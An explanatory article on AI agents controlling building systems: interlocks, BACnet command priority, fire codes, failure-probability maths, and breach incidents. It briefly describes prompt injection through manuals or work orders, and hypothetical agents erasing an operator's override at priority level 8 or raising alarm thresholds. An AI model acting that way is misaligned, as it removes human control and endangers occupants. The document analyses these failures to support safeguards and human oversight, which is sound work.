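# Human override and failure modes when AI agents control physical building systems

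## How a building is controlled and where an AI agent fits in

A building management system (BMS) is the set of computers, controllers and network links that runs the heating, cooling, ventilation and related equipment of a large building. Most modern buildings are built with one, and owners can add one to an older building. Engineers class it as operational technology (OT), meaning computer systems that sense or change the physical world. For decades, a BMS followed fixed rules written by engineers. Since the mid-2010s, some owners have let software trained on data choose the settings instead, and since about 2023, researchers and vendors have been connecting large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to building data and controls. The practical questions are how much such software may do by itself, who notices when it goes wrong, and what happens when a person takes back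 control.

### From software to valve

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the control loop, which is the basis of building control. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, fan, motor or switch) changes the physical process to bring the two together. Loops can also be layered, with a supervisory controller, the software that chooses setpoints and schedules, sending targets to the local controllers beneath it and collecting their readings.

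On a warm afternoon, for example, a large office building might be cooled by a chiller, a refrigeration machine that cools water for pumps to circulate. To save electricity, the supervisory controller raises the chilled-water setpoint from 42°F to 42.5°F (about 5.6°C to 5.8°C). The command goes first to the BMS, which may check it against safety limits and alter it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials in which the BMS could do this. The chiller's local controller then receives the new target. The water leaving the machine is now 0.5°F too cold, so the controller reduces the compressor's output.

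Slightly warmer water now reaches the coils. Fans blow the office's air over them, and the air comes off warmer too, so another local controller opens the coil's water valve further. If a fourth-floor room still drifts above its setpoint, its variable air volume box, a metal box with a movable flap, lets in more air. Thermometers on the pipe, in the duct and on the office wall send temperatures to the BMS, and the supervisory controller reads them before its next decision.

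The supervisory controller changed only one setpoint, and the local loops adjusted the equipment to meet it. Some of those adjustments reduced the intended saving, since pumps and fans may now work harder. Because the local loops compensate, buildings are fairly tolerant of mediocre supervision, but a bad setpoint can also go unnoticed for hours, until a valve is fully open and can't compensate any further. An operator can intervene at most points in this chain, by typing a new setpoint at the BMS screen or by switching equipment to manual mode, which gives people complete control of it.

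### What a wrong command costs

NIST's description of building automation includes fire systems, lighting and door access as well as heating and cooling. One network may therefore carry commands that differ greatly in importance, so it helps to sort the equipment by how much harm a mistake could do.

Energy and comfort systems are the chillers, boilers, fans, pumps and lights. A wrong command here usually wastes money, causes complaints and wears machinery, and its effects develop slowly enough for someone to correct them. But an overheated server room needs a prompt response, and *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, puts emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown in its highest risk class. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) The group a command belongs to therefore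 depends on its consequences rather than on the type of equipment.

Door access works on a shorter timescale. A reader sends a badge's data to a door controller, which checks it with a server that stores everyone's permissions and is sometimes in the cloud. The door unlocks only if the server authorizes it. A wrong command can lock staff out or let an intruder in, and relocking the door does not help once the intruder is inside.

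Life-safety systems (fire alarms, smoke control and exit door release) protect people in an emergency. A wrong or missing command can kill someone, and because these systems are rarely needed, a fault can go unnoticed until there is a fire. NIST describes safety systems that bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold, and says designers often keep them independent so that a failure in ordinary control does not disable them. Its main examples are chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, where such systems historically had no connection to the other controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate. In an office building, the fire alarm panel has the corresponding role. An exit door with a badge reader belongs to both the security and life-safety groups, since it should be locked for security but unlocked in a fire.

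### Learned controllers and LLM agents

A learned controller is a supervisory controller whose choices come from a model trained on data. Luo and colleagues describe one that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on the chiller plants of a university and a commercial complex. Every five minutes it took in 50 readings (temperatures, flow rates, which machines were on) and output 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of past actions which actions score best. The score was the negative of the plant's energy use, so lower energy use scored higher.

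Each cycle began with about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, all within the permitted limits for the commands themselves. A group of neural networks predicted, for each candidate, the energy use and the later values of the readings that had to stay within bounds. The program then kept only the candidates that satisfied

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading, σ is the spread between their predictions, α sets how much caution that spread earns, and u is the bound. From what remained it usually took the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. Now and then it tried a less certain one in order to learn from the result.

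The plants had 59 constraints on commands and 24 on readings. Software can enforce a constraint on a command, such as "never ask for water below 40°F", with certainty because it can check the number before sending it. A constraint on a reading, such as "never let the supply water rise above 50°F", applies to future conditions, so it holds only if the forecast is right. Luo and colleagues wrote that they could not guarantee that such constraints would hold.

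An LLM agent is a large language model that can read building data and issue commands through software tools. A tool is a function that the developers expose to the model, such as fetching the last hour's temperatures, searching a manual or writing a setpoint. The agent starts work when a message or an alarm arrives. The model receives text, such as a tenant's complaint, a work order or a page of the manual, and produces text in response. Some of that text is a tool call, which ordinary software executes before returning the result as more text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take one call or twenty.

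Neubauer and colleagues found reported response times of seconds to minutes for agents that chain several steps, and about two seconds per step for one chiller-control design. That is fast enough for deciding how many chillers to run but too slow for the fastest local control loops. These studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o most often, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

Repeatability also differs. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, notes that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input may produce different responses. The learned controller at Trane's sites also had some randomness, in its occasional experiments, but it chose from a fixed list of 12 values whose ranges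 an engineer could check beforehand. What an LLM agent can do depends on its tools. If a tool can write to any point in the BMS, the agent can bypass the supervisory level and command a single valve.

The two types overlap in practice. A developer can run a language model on a timer, or use one to tune a conventional optimiser. The agencies' guidance places predictive machine learning mostly at the operating levels near the equipment, and LLMs mostly in business systems that work on exported data. Giving an LLM agent write access to a BMS removes this separation between LLMs and the equipment.

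### How much the software may do alone

The software can have one of three degrees of authority. It can advise, leaving a person to decide and carry out the change. It can act after a person approves, which is known as having a human in the loop. Or it can act without approval.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's data centres moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control. From 2016, a system recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and implemented by hand. The operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work. The next version sent its commands directly, every five minutes. This is the company's own account, but the motive it gives is believable and likely to recur, because supervision takes work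 and the people who do it may be the first to want less of it.

Requiring an operator's approval falls between having the software advise and letting it act alone. An operator who receives advice must still turn it into a command, while one who approves a ready-made command only has to click. If the operator approves every request, the software is effectively acting alone. The agencies make a similar distinction between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a site's existing procedure for changes, and active AI, which directly influences control and where problems can escalate before operators notice them.

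Neubauer and colleagues use four levels. The agent acts alone in the top two, with low stakes in one and high stakes in the other. This split is sensible because an agent's authority can vary within a building. The same agent might act alone on chilled water within a two-degree range, need approval to change the holiday schedule, and only advise on doors. Product descriptions are seldom so exact. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that the agents in Honeywell's Forge Cognition autonomously coordinate actions, while *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that humans will run the platform for now.

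### Taking control back

An override is a command from a person or a higher-ranked system that replaces the controller's command. For example, holding the door-open button in a lift overrides the timer that would otherwise close the doors.

An interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks or forces an action when a specified condition holds, regardless of the controller's commands. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door, even if time remains on the timer.

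A fail-safe state is the condition equipment enters by itself when it loses power, signal or control. Designers choose this state to minimise harm. For example, a lorry's spring brakes clamp shut if the air pressure holding them off leaks away.

A fallback controller is the conventional rule-based controller that takes over when the AI fails or someone switches the AI off. For example, a smart thermostat that loses its internet connection may fall back to its stored weekly schedule.

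Real installations combine human override with automatic fallback. In Google's system, a human override supersedes any AI action, and an operator who leaves AI mode switches the plant to the on-site rules. If the system violates a safety constraint, it leaves AI control automatically and makes the transfer gradually to avoid sudden changes. A fallback controller keeps the building running, whereas a fail-safe state may only hold a damper or valve in a set position.

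Neither one undoes what has already happened to the water and the air. When Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the ordinary rules, they discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. An operator who overrides a bad cooling decision should expect a similar delay, because the command changes at once but the rooms take time to respond.

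### Five groups of failure

Failures in this kind of control fall into five groups.

1. Wrong command. The readings are right and the software still picks a bad setting. Luo and colleagues found that their model would often ignore the proposed settings altogether. Its training history came from fixed rules that rarely varied them, so it could predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone, which is no help in comparing one setting with another. With language models, Neubauer and colleagues warn of explanations that are plausible and false, and of generated building models that run without error but describe the wrong building.

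2. Right command on bad data. The choice would be correct if the readings were true. At one of Trane's sites the temperature sensors had drifted. With a single chiller running, the sensor at its outlet and the one on the shared pipe should nearly agree, and they did not always do so; after a recalibration the readings jumped. Cryptic or inconsistent sensor names create another version of the problem, because software can take an accurate reading from the wrong place.

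3. Lost control. Commands or readings stop getting through. A cloud-hosted model adds its provider's outages and usage limits to the building's own power cuts and network faults, which is why Neubauer and colleagues want a fallback controller or operator override that works without the LLM.

4. Hijacked control. An outsider determines the commands, perhaps with a stolen password, perhaps through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an LLM reads that the model then treats as an instruction. Manuals and work orders can carry such text, and Neubauer and colleagues found few designs that check where it came from. The older routes remain open too: NIST warns that the risk of cyberattack rises significantly as building controls join corporate networks and the cloud.

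5. A human who cannot or does not step in. The operator may be absent, busy with other alarms, out of practice at running the plant by hand, or too trusting of the software to look. The agencies' guidance lists both false alarms from AI and the erosion of manual skills among its risks.

The groups need different remedies. A cap on setpoints will catch many wrong commands but won't help with a drifting thermometer, because a command based on the false reading can be well within the cap. A single event can also involve several groups. For example, a bad sensor can lead to overcooling, which sets off a string of alarms that the operator then mutes.

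Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Engineering rules record what designers have agreed to require. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen but give little indication of how often. Alarm studies and experiments on people who supervise automation measure human behaviour, often in hospitals or industrial control rooms. Field trials show how AI controllers performed in particular buildings, stress tests provoke failures on purpose, and official guidance and law show what authorities expect of owners. Much of this evidence comes from buildings with no AI in them. That hardly matters for loss of control, because a damper without power behaves the same way whatever software last commanded it. The evidence on break-ins through stolen passwords applies nearly as well. Older buildings are a much poorer guide to the wrong commands a language model might issue, and the evidence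 on those is recent and comes mostly from simulation.

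## Engineering rules for interlocks, command priority and safe failure

Engineers had rules for containing a bad controller long before controllers learned from data. Most of those rules assume that the controller will eventually issue a wrong command, so they put the protection outside it. That suits an AI agent well, because nobody can list its possible mistakes in advance the way an engineer can for a short fixed program.

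### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

A mechanical interlock works through physical parts. A fire damper, for example, is a steel flap in a duct at the point where the duct passes through a fire-rated wall. A metal link holds the flap open. When the link melts, at about 74°C (165°F), a spring or the flap's own weight closes the flap, and no command can hold it open.

An electrical interlock works through wiring. In a cold climate, an air handler (the cabinet of fans, filters and coils that supplies part of a building with air) usually has a freeze thermostat, whose sensing tube runs across the face of the water coil. If part of the tube gets close to freezing, a contact opens in the circuit that feeds the fan's starter, and the fan stops even if the BMS is still commanding it on.

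A software interlock is a few lines of code that, for example, stop a fan if the duct pressure passes a limit. It costs almost nothing and can combine several readings, which a thermostat can't. But it often runs on the same processor as the ordinary control program and reads the same sensors, so one crash, bad update or drifting sensor can disable both control and protection.

An interlock's independence from the controller is a matter of degree. A limit in the BMS that checks an AI's setpoints is independent of the AI model but still relies on the same thermometers. If an LLM agent has a tool that can edit BMS programs, the limit isn't independent of the agent at all. A practical way to judge an interlock is to list everything it shares with the controller, including the people and software that can reprogram both.

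ASHRAE (2024), the US-based society of heating and cooling engineers, requires this separation in its sample specification for building automation. Where a smoke damper also serves ordinary ventilation, the specification calls for two contacts at the damper so that the fire alarm takes precedence over the HVAC command. Where an electronic drive runs a life-safety fan, a wired input forces the drive to a preset speed. The specification assigns the damper's comfort-control wiring to the automation contractor and its fire wiring to the electrical contractor.

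### The Therac-25

The best-known case for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which made the Therac-25, had installed eleven of them.

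The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths from the Therac-25 at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed the error because the older machine's hardware interlocks kept it from hurting anyone. The two machines differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is closer to an experiment than most evidence about interlocks.

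In its March 1983 safety analysis of the machine, AECL excluded residual programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them, and considered only computer failures caused by hardware. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. The raw beam saturated the machine's dose sensors, so they indicated a low dose. Leveson and Turner concluded that the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

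AECL first proposed to correct the individual software errors. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called that plan insufficient and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable as well. AECL also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

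The same reasoning applies to learned controllers and LLM agents, whose developers can't enumerate all their errors either. It is strongest where harm is fast or irreversible, as with boilers, smoke fans and doors. It is weaker for a chilled-water setpoint, since a hardware limit on every such point would cost more than the mistakes. Owners should also check that a supposed hardware interlock really is one. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective thirty years later, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

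### BACnet's sixteen levels

Interlocks rule out certain actions. When commands for the remaining actions conflict, most large building systems determine which one takes effect using BACnet, the communication standard that ASHRAE maintains. ASHRAE (2025) quotes the rule in full in an official answer to a user's query. Each point that accepts ranked commands, such as a fan's on/off output, has a table of 16 slots called the priority array, ranked from level 1 (highest) to level 16 (lowest). A slot holds either a commanded value or Null, which means no command at that level. The point continuously takes its value from the highest-ranking slot that isn't Null. To release a command, the sender writes Null to the same slot.

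The BACnet standard reserves five of its 16 priority levels. Chipkin, a supplier of BACnet products, lists them in *What is a BACnet priority array?*: level 1 is for manual life-safety commands, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times (which protect motors from rapid restarts) and 8 for the manual operator. Designers can assign the other eleven.

Suppose an AI commands a supply fan at priority level 14, and the building also uses that fan for smoke control. The fan defaults to off when every priority slot is Null.

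| Event | Level 2: smoke control | Level 8: operator | Level 14: AI | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes "on" | Null | Null | On | On |
| Operator writes "off" | Null | Off | On | Off |
| Smoke control writes "on" | On | Off | On | On |
| Smoke control releases | Null | Off | On | Off |
| Operator releases | Null | Null | On | On |
| AI releases | Null | Null | Null | Off (default) |

A smoke-control "on" command starts the fan even if the operator has commanded it "off", so the operator's override doesn't protect a technician who is changing a belt. For this reason, US workplace rules don't accept a control command or selector switch as isolation. The technician has to open a disconnect switch and padlock it.

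The other is the operator's release, after which the fan restarts on an AI command that may be hours old. A learned controller that writes every five minutes keeps its slot current, but an LLM agent that handled one complaint and then stopped running leaves its "on" command in the array until something clears it. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues) recommends that external software supervising a building send a heartbeat, a signal with every update that shows the link is alive. If the heartbeat stops, the BMS returns to its own control sequences. For an agent that writes only occasionally, the local program could clear the agent's slot after a set time, whether or not the link is alive.

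### The forgotten override and the agent at level 8

An operator's command at level 8 does not expire. The trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer describes staff who override a point to relieve a temporary problem and never release it, or who use a permanent override because they haven't updated the schedule. Until someone releases the override, every command from an AI at level 14 goes into its slot but has no effect. The BMS accepts the write as valid, so the AI receives no error message.

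Granderson and colleagues give an example from a single field test. Shortly after 2 p.m. on 1 August, an override fixed a chilled-water valve at partly open. The air had not been cold enough even with the valve fully open, so the override made things worse. The monitoring software diagnosed the problem, an operator authorised the correction, and the valve reopened at about 9 a.m. the next day, some 19 hours after the override began. People in the test were looking for exactly this fault, and an override can last far longer without such monitoring.

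The remedy is to compare the commanded value with the value in force and to check the priority array for old entries. This matters as much for a learned controller as for staff, because a controller that trains on its own command history will otherwise learn from the period when its commands were blocked that the valve has no effect. An acknowledgement from the device isn't enough. ASHRAE's ruling concerns one case in which BACnet requires a device to ignore a release and still report success, because the value has no priority array.

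According to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, output points always have a priority array, but manufacturers choose whether to include one for the "value" points that often hold setpoints. Without an array, the most recent write takes effect. An operator's new setpoint may therefore last only until the AI's next update, with no array entry to show that a person intervened. Since supervisory controllers mostly write setpoints, an owner should find out which setpoints have arrays before relying on manual override.

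Suppose the installer lets the agent write at level 8 because its commands keep getting blocked. Each level has only one slot, so the agent's "on" replaces the operator's "off". If the operator then writes a new command, the agent can erase it by releasing level 8. The sender sets the priority in the write request, and the array doesn't check whether the sender is authorized to use that level. The software between the agent and the BMS therefore has to enforce the restriction by rejecting any write at a higher priority than the agent's assigned level. Instructing the agent to use level 14 isn't enough, because the model may not follow the instruction.

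To clear old overrides, an agent needs permission to write Null at level 8, which lets it cancel the operator's commands. Granderson and colleagues give maintenance staff the final authority to release overrides, and it seems right for the agent to find old overrides and leave staff to clear them. Better records help staff decide whether to release an override. ASHRAE describes BACnet properties that store who issued the active command and when, and the University of Calgary requires its building graphics to show the priority of every point that accepts commands.

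### What fire and building codes require

Codes vary by country and city. The International Mechanical Code, a US model code, generally requires smoke detectors in air systems that move more than 2,000 cubic feet a minute (about 940 litres a second), for example. A detector that senses smoke must shut the system down so that the fan doesn't spread the smoke.

In a building with smoke control, some fans have to run during a fire. KMC Controls' *Smoke Control Manual* (2008), written for installers of the company's equipment, describes one common method. Fans extract air from the zone with the fire to keep the pressure there low. Neighbouring zones receive only outdoor air, and their exhaust fans stay off so that smoke doesn't leak in. Because the same fan may have to stop in one fire and run continuously in another, an agent can't be programmed with a single safe state for it. The fire system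 should make the choice, since it has the information about where the smoke is.

Smoke control also overrides some interlocks. The KMC manual calls for it to bypass the freeze thermostat, the duct smoke detector and the manual switch on the fan's starter, and to let the fan run until it fails. Bypassing the freeze thermostat can let a coil freeze, but that is a small loss in a fire. The high-pressure limit and the motor's overload protection stay active, because a burst duct would end smoke control and a burning motor would add to the hazard.

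Firefighters get their own panel, usually near the main entrance, with a diagram of the building and a switch for each zone. Its commands come first. Trane's smoke-control manual, in *Chapter 7 Programming*, gives the order in UL 864, the US product standard for fire alarm control equipment:

1. manual commands at the firefighters' panel
2. manual smoke-control commands from elsewhere
3. the first automatic smoke-control sequence
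4. all other operation, manual or automatic

The automatic sequence does not have to override manual smoke-control commands already in place, so a late detector trip need not undo a firefighter's decision. An AI that manages comfort belongs in the last class, with the operator at the BMS screen.

The panel must also show whether each large fan is actually running, which KMC determines from the air pressure across the fan. A command that fails to take effect sets off a light and a sound. Most comfort controls require less proof, but this stricter standard is worth applying to any agent that reports a job as done. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to select a building automation system* warns that UL 864 compliance adds significant cost, and that designers typically need it when building automation runs smoke management. That cost is another reason to keep an experimental agent off smoke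 management equipment.

Lifts follow a similar principle under ASME A17.1, the North American lift safety code. Smoke in a lift lobby, machine room or shaft triggers a recall, in which the cars travel to a designated floor, open their doors and stop answering calls. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to an alternate one. A firefighter with a key can then run a car from inside. The lift controller carries out the recall on a signal from the fire alarm, so an agent that manages lift traffic is not involved and does not need the ability to cancel it.

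Exit doors must keep intruders out but always let occupants leave. In the lock trade, a "fail-safe" lock unlocks when power is lost, and a "fail-secure" lock stays locked. On an ordinary exit door, fail-secure applies only to the outside handle. The inside lever draws back the latch through a direct mechanical link that needs no power, badge or software, so people can still leave during a power cut.

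An electromagnetic lock holds a steel plate on the door for as long as current flows, and it usually has no latch for a lever to withdraw. Without a latch, the only way to free the door is to cut the current, which unlocks it from both sides. The International Building Code allows such locks under certain conditions. In one common arrangement, a sensor unlocks the door as someone approaches from inside, and the door also unlocks if the sensor or the lock loses power. The fire alarm and a button near the door must each unlock it too. The button must interrupt the lock's power directly, independently of other electronics, and keep the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds.

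The type of lock therefore determines how much harm a wrong command can do. If the inside lever is mechanical, an agent can lock people out but not in. With a magnetic lock, only the button, the sensor and the fire alarm connection keep people from being locked in, so an agent should not be able to disable any of them.

Stairwells need one more rule, because a stair can fill with smoke while people are in it. In high-rise buildings, the code lets owners lock doors against entry from the stair only if the fire command centre can unlock them all at once. The doors must stay latched when unlocked so they still hold back fire and smoke.

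### How likely an interlock is to fail

An interlock can be broken when it is needed. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts, expresses this risk as the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). A demand is an occasion when the interlock has to act.

Take a single-channel interlock, with one sensor and one relay, that fails silently at a rate of λ per hour. A technician tests it every T hours and repairs any fault. The chance that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the number is small. The chance climbs from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so on average

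PFDavg ≈ λT/2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the same formula, assuming repairs take little time. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.0044, or about one failure in 228 demands. That falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

How often harm follows depends on the controller as well:

hazardous events per year ≈ demands per year × PFDavg

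Suppose conventional control lets a boiler reach its high-temperature cut-out once in 50 years. The expected rate of hazardous events is 0.02 × 0.0044, or about one in 11,400 years. If a poor controller lets it reach the cut-out once in five years, the rate rises tenfold, to about one in 1,140 years, even though the interlock hasn't changed and its certificate is still valid. An owner of 1,000 such buildings would go from expecting one event in about 11 years to expecting nearly one a year.

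Optimising software could plausibly have this effect. The cheapest setting is often at a permitted limit, and a small disturbance can push equipment running close to a limit past it. The owner could return to the original risk by testing the interlock ten times as often, roughly every five weeks, or by adding a second one.

The formula holds only when demands are rare. HSE limits its use to cases where demands occur no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as tests. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, trace the second condition to the 1998 edition of the standard. Beyond that range the interlock is in constant use, and the rate of hazardous events approaches the interlock's failure rate, about once in 114 years in this example. An agent that treats a safety cut-out as an ordinary thermostat triggers it more often and moves the rate of hazardous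 events towards that figure.

Demands are also easy to count, because the BMS can log every interlock trip. An owner can't wait 1,140 years to find out whether a new controller is worse than the old one, but a rise in trips over the first few months would be a good reason to switch the new one off.

### What the calculation leaves out

A second interlock helps less than simple multiplication suggests, because one cause can disable both. Flooding might do it, or a wrong calibration by the same technician. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) handle this with a factor β, the share of failures that strike both channels together. For two channels, either of which can stop the hazard, and leaving out repair time and self-detected faults, they reduce to

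PFDavg ≈ (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With the same λ and T and no shared causes, the second channel would cut PFDavg about 170-fold, to 0.000026. If β is 10%, a value assumed for illustration, PFDavg is 0.00046, less than a tenfold improvement, and shared causes account for about 95% of it. Spending on different sensors, separate power and separate wiring routes therefore improves safety more than spending on a third identical switch. β is largely a matter of judgement, and the result depends heavily on it.

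The yearly test may also miss some dangerous failures. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, notes that engineers often misunderstand or overlook proof-test coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a test can find. A technician who triggers a fan shutdown from the alarm panel has tested the relay and the wiring but not the smoke detector. Suppose the yearly test finds 70% of dangerous failures and the rest persist until an overhaul every ten years. PFDavg is then 0.7 × 0.0044 + 0.3 × 0.044, or about 0.016, which is nearly four times the advertised figure and one integrity level worse.

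β and λ account only for hazards that someone has listed. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 had numbers for the events it listed, but it left out programming errors. Leveson and Turner add that coding errors were an unusual cause of computer-related accidents, and that most came from faulty requirements, such as a situation the designers had left out. Such omissions matter more for an LLM agent because it can combine permitted commands in ways no designer considered. An agent might close dampers to save energy while starting an exhaust fan to clear a smell. Even with both commands inside their limits, the resulting suction could make an exit door hard to open. An interlock on duct pressure or door force would catch that, but only if someone had thought to install it.

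λ itself describes parts that wear out or break at random. A language model's mistakes don't arrive at a constant rate per hour; they depend on what it reads and on which version is running. It makes more sense to calculate the reliability of the interlock and measure the demands that the agent places on it than to assign the agent a failure rate.

The building industry has a poor record on maintenance. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed fault reports from software monitoring 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 of the terminal units that feed individual rooms. On an average day, 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. Supply-air temperature sensors were among the parts with faults that were both common and persistent. Some reports will have been false, and the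 sample doesn't represent all US buildings, though owners who pay for such software may well maintain their equipment better than most.

These percentages come from comfort systems, so they can't be used as failure rates for fire or safety interlocks, which have their own inspection rules. Occupants complain when a comfort system fails, but equipment that runs only in an emergency can fail without anyone noticing. The KMC manual therefore calls for a weekly self-test of such equipment, compared with the yearly test in the calculation above.

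## Incident reports: the Target breach and attacks on building controls

Interlocks and command priorities limit what a bad command can do, but neither checks who sent it. The best-known warning about that gap is the 2013 theft of payment card data from the US retailer Target. The evidence doesn't support the common description of the theft as a break-in through the air conditioning, but the incident still matters to any owner whose contractors log in from outside.

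### The Target breach

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach. The majority staff relied on press accounts, outside analyses and public testimony, and wrote before Target had finished its forensic examination, so several steps remain uncertain.

At least two months before the thefts began, attackers emailed malicious software to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and HVAC contractor in Pennsylvania. They stole Fazio's login for Target's network and entered the network on about 12 November 2013. Senate staff could not establish how they then reached the tills. The attackers first put card-stealing software on a few tills, and by 30 November it was on most of them. The breach exposed about 40 million credit and debit card accounts, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers.

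Target's intrusion detection software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed the program that would carry the data out, and again when they updated it two days later. A separate antivirus product had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not act on any of these warnings, the first of which came before any card data had left the company. The US Department of Justice told Target about the breach on 12 December, and Target removed most of the malicious software on 15 December.

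The detection software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but the team had not allowed it to, which kept a human in the loop. This can be a reasonable choice because automatic deletion sometimes removes programs the company needs. But it only works if someone reads the alerts. The Senate staff suggest that if the system raised alarms often, people may have mistaken this alert, which had only a generic name, for a false positive. That would be alarm fatigue, but it is a guess, and the account of the ignored alerts comes from a single Bloomberg Businessweek article.

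The separation between Target's networks also seems to have been weak. A former member of its security team told the security reporter Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014) that the server behind the contractors' billing portal probably had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. A former manager of Target's vendors said that the company only rarely required contractors to use a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, partly defended that policy, saying that Target had no need to demand a second proof from everyone if it believed it had isolated the payment network. An outside assessor had certified the payment network as compliant with the card industry's security standard in September, about two months before the break-in.

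### Where the HVAC version came from

Krebs first named Fazio on 5 February 2014, in *Target Hackers Broke in Via HVAC Company* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014). He wrote that it wasn't clear why Target would have given an HVAC company access to its network. An unnamed security expert at a large retailer, describing retail practice in general, said that retailers often monitor energy use and temperatures in their stores, and that the vendors of those systems need to log in to maintain them.

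Fazio Mechanical Services replied the next day. Its *Statement on Target data breach* says the company's data connection with Target was only for "electronic billing, contract submission and project management" and denies that the company remotely monitored or controlled Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* printed the denial, then quoted staff at several security companies on how an attacker might get from heating controls to tills. Readers could easily conclude that the attackers had taken this route.

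Fazio had an obvious interest in playing down its role, and investigators disputed its claim, in the same statement, that its security met industry practice. But its account of the connection's purpose is believable. The Senate staff describe it in the same terms, and a former Target employee told Krebs that nearly all contractors used portals for billing and project work. The case is good evidence about vendor access, weak separation of networks and unheeded warnings, but it provides no evidence that anyone hijacked an HVAC system.

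The corrected account of the Target breach is more worrying for owners considering an AI service, because a login meant for invoices was enough to start a theft on this scale. A company that runs a building's supervisory controller from the cloud needs a login that can write setpoints, so anyone who steals it has control of the plant from the start. Owners can require a second proof of identity, restrict the account to the points the service needs, and keep those points on a separate network.

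The Senate staff also suggest monitoring where a vendor's login is used, although they thought it unlikely that the attackers were still using Fazio's login when they reached the tills. The same check suits an AI agent. If the agent's account has only ever written chilled-water setpoints, its first write to a door controller is worth blocking, whether the cause is a stolen login, a prompt injection or the model's own mistake.

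### Google's office in Sydney

In 2013, security researchers gained access to a BMS at Google's Wharf 7 office but left it unchanged. iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* reports that Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, of the security company Cylance, obtained the system's top-level password. They reached control panels from which an intruder could have overridden equipment and modified alarms. They told Google, which quickly took the system offline, and iTnews mentions no disruption to the office. Google said the system had no link to its corporate network and could not control electricity or lifts.

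The BMS ran on software from Tridium, which Greentech Media says belongs to Honeywell. Patches for the flaws had been available since the previous year, but nobody had installed them at Wharf 7. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that engineers and building managers usually look after these systems and IT security teams rarely deal with them. That is a likelier explanation for the missing patches than a shortage of security expertise at a company like Google.

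Access to alarms is as serious as access to equipment. Anyone who can raise an alarm threshold can leave operators looking at a normal screen while a server room overheats. An AI agent with the same permission could do this without an attacker, for instance after someone asks it to reduce nuisance alarms.

### The Austrian hotel

Hackers encrypted the computers of the Seehotel Jägerwirt, a lakeside hotel in Austria, and staff could not make new key cards for one day, according to the hotel's managing director, Christoph Brandstätter. In January 2017, news outlets wrongly reported that the hackers had locked guests in their rooms. IBTimes UK reported that The Local, an English-language news site that had carried the claim, changed its headline and explained that guests had been free to leave but unable to get back in. Brandstätter, however, said that nobody had been locked in or out.

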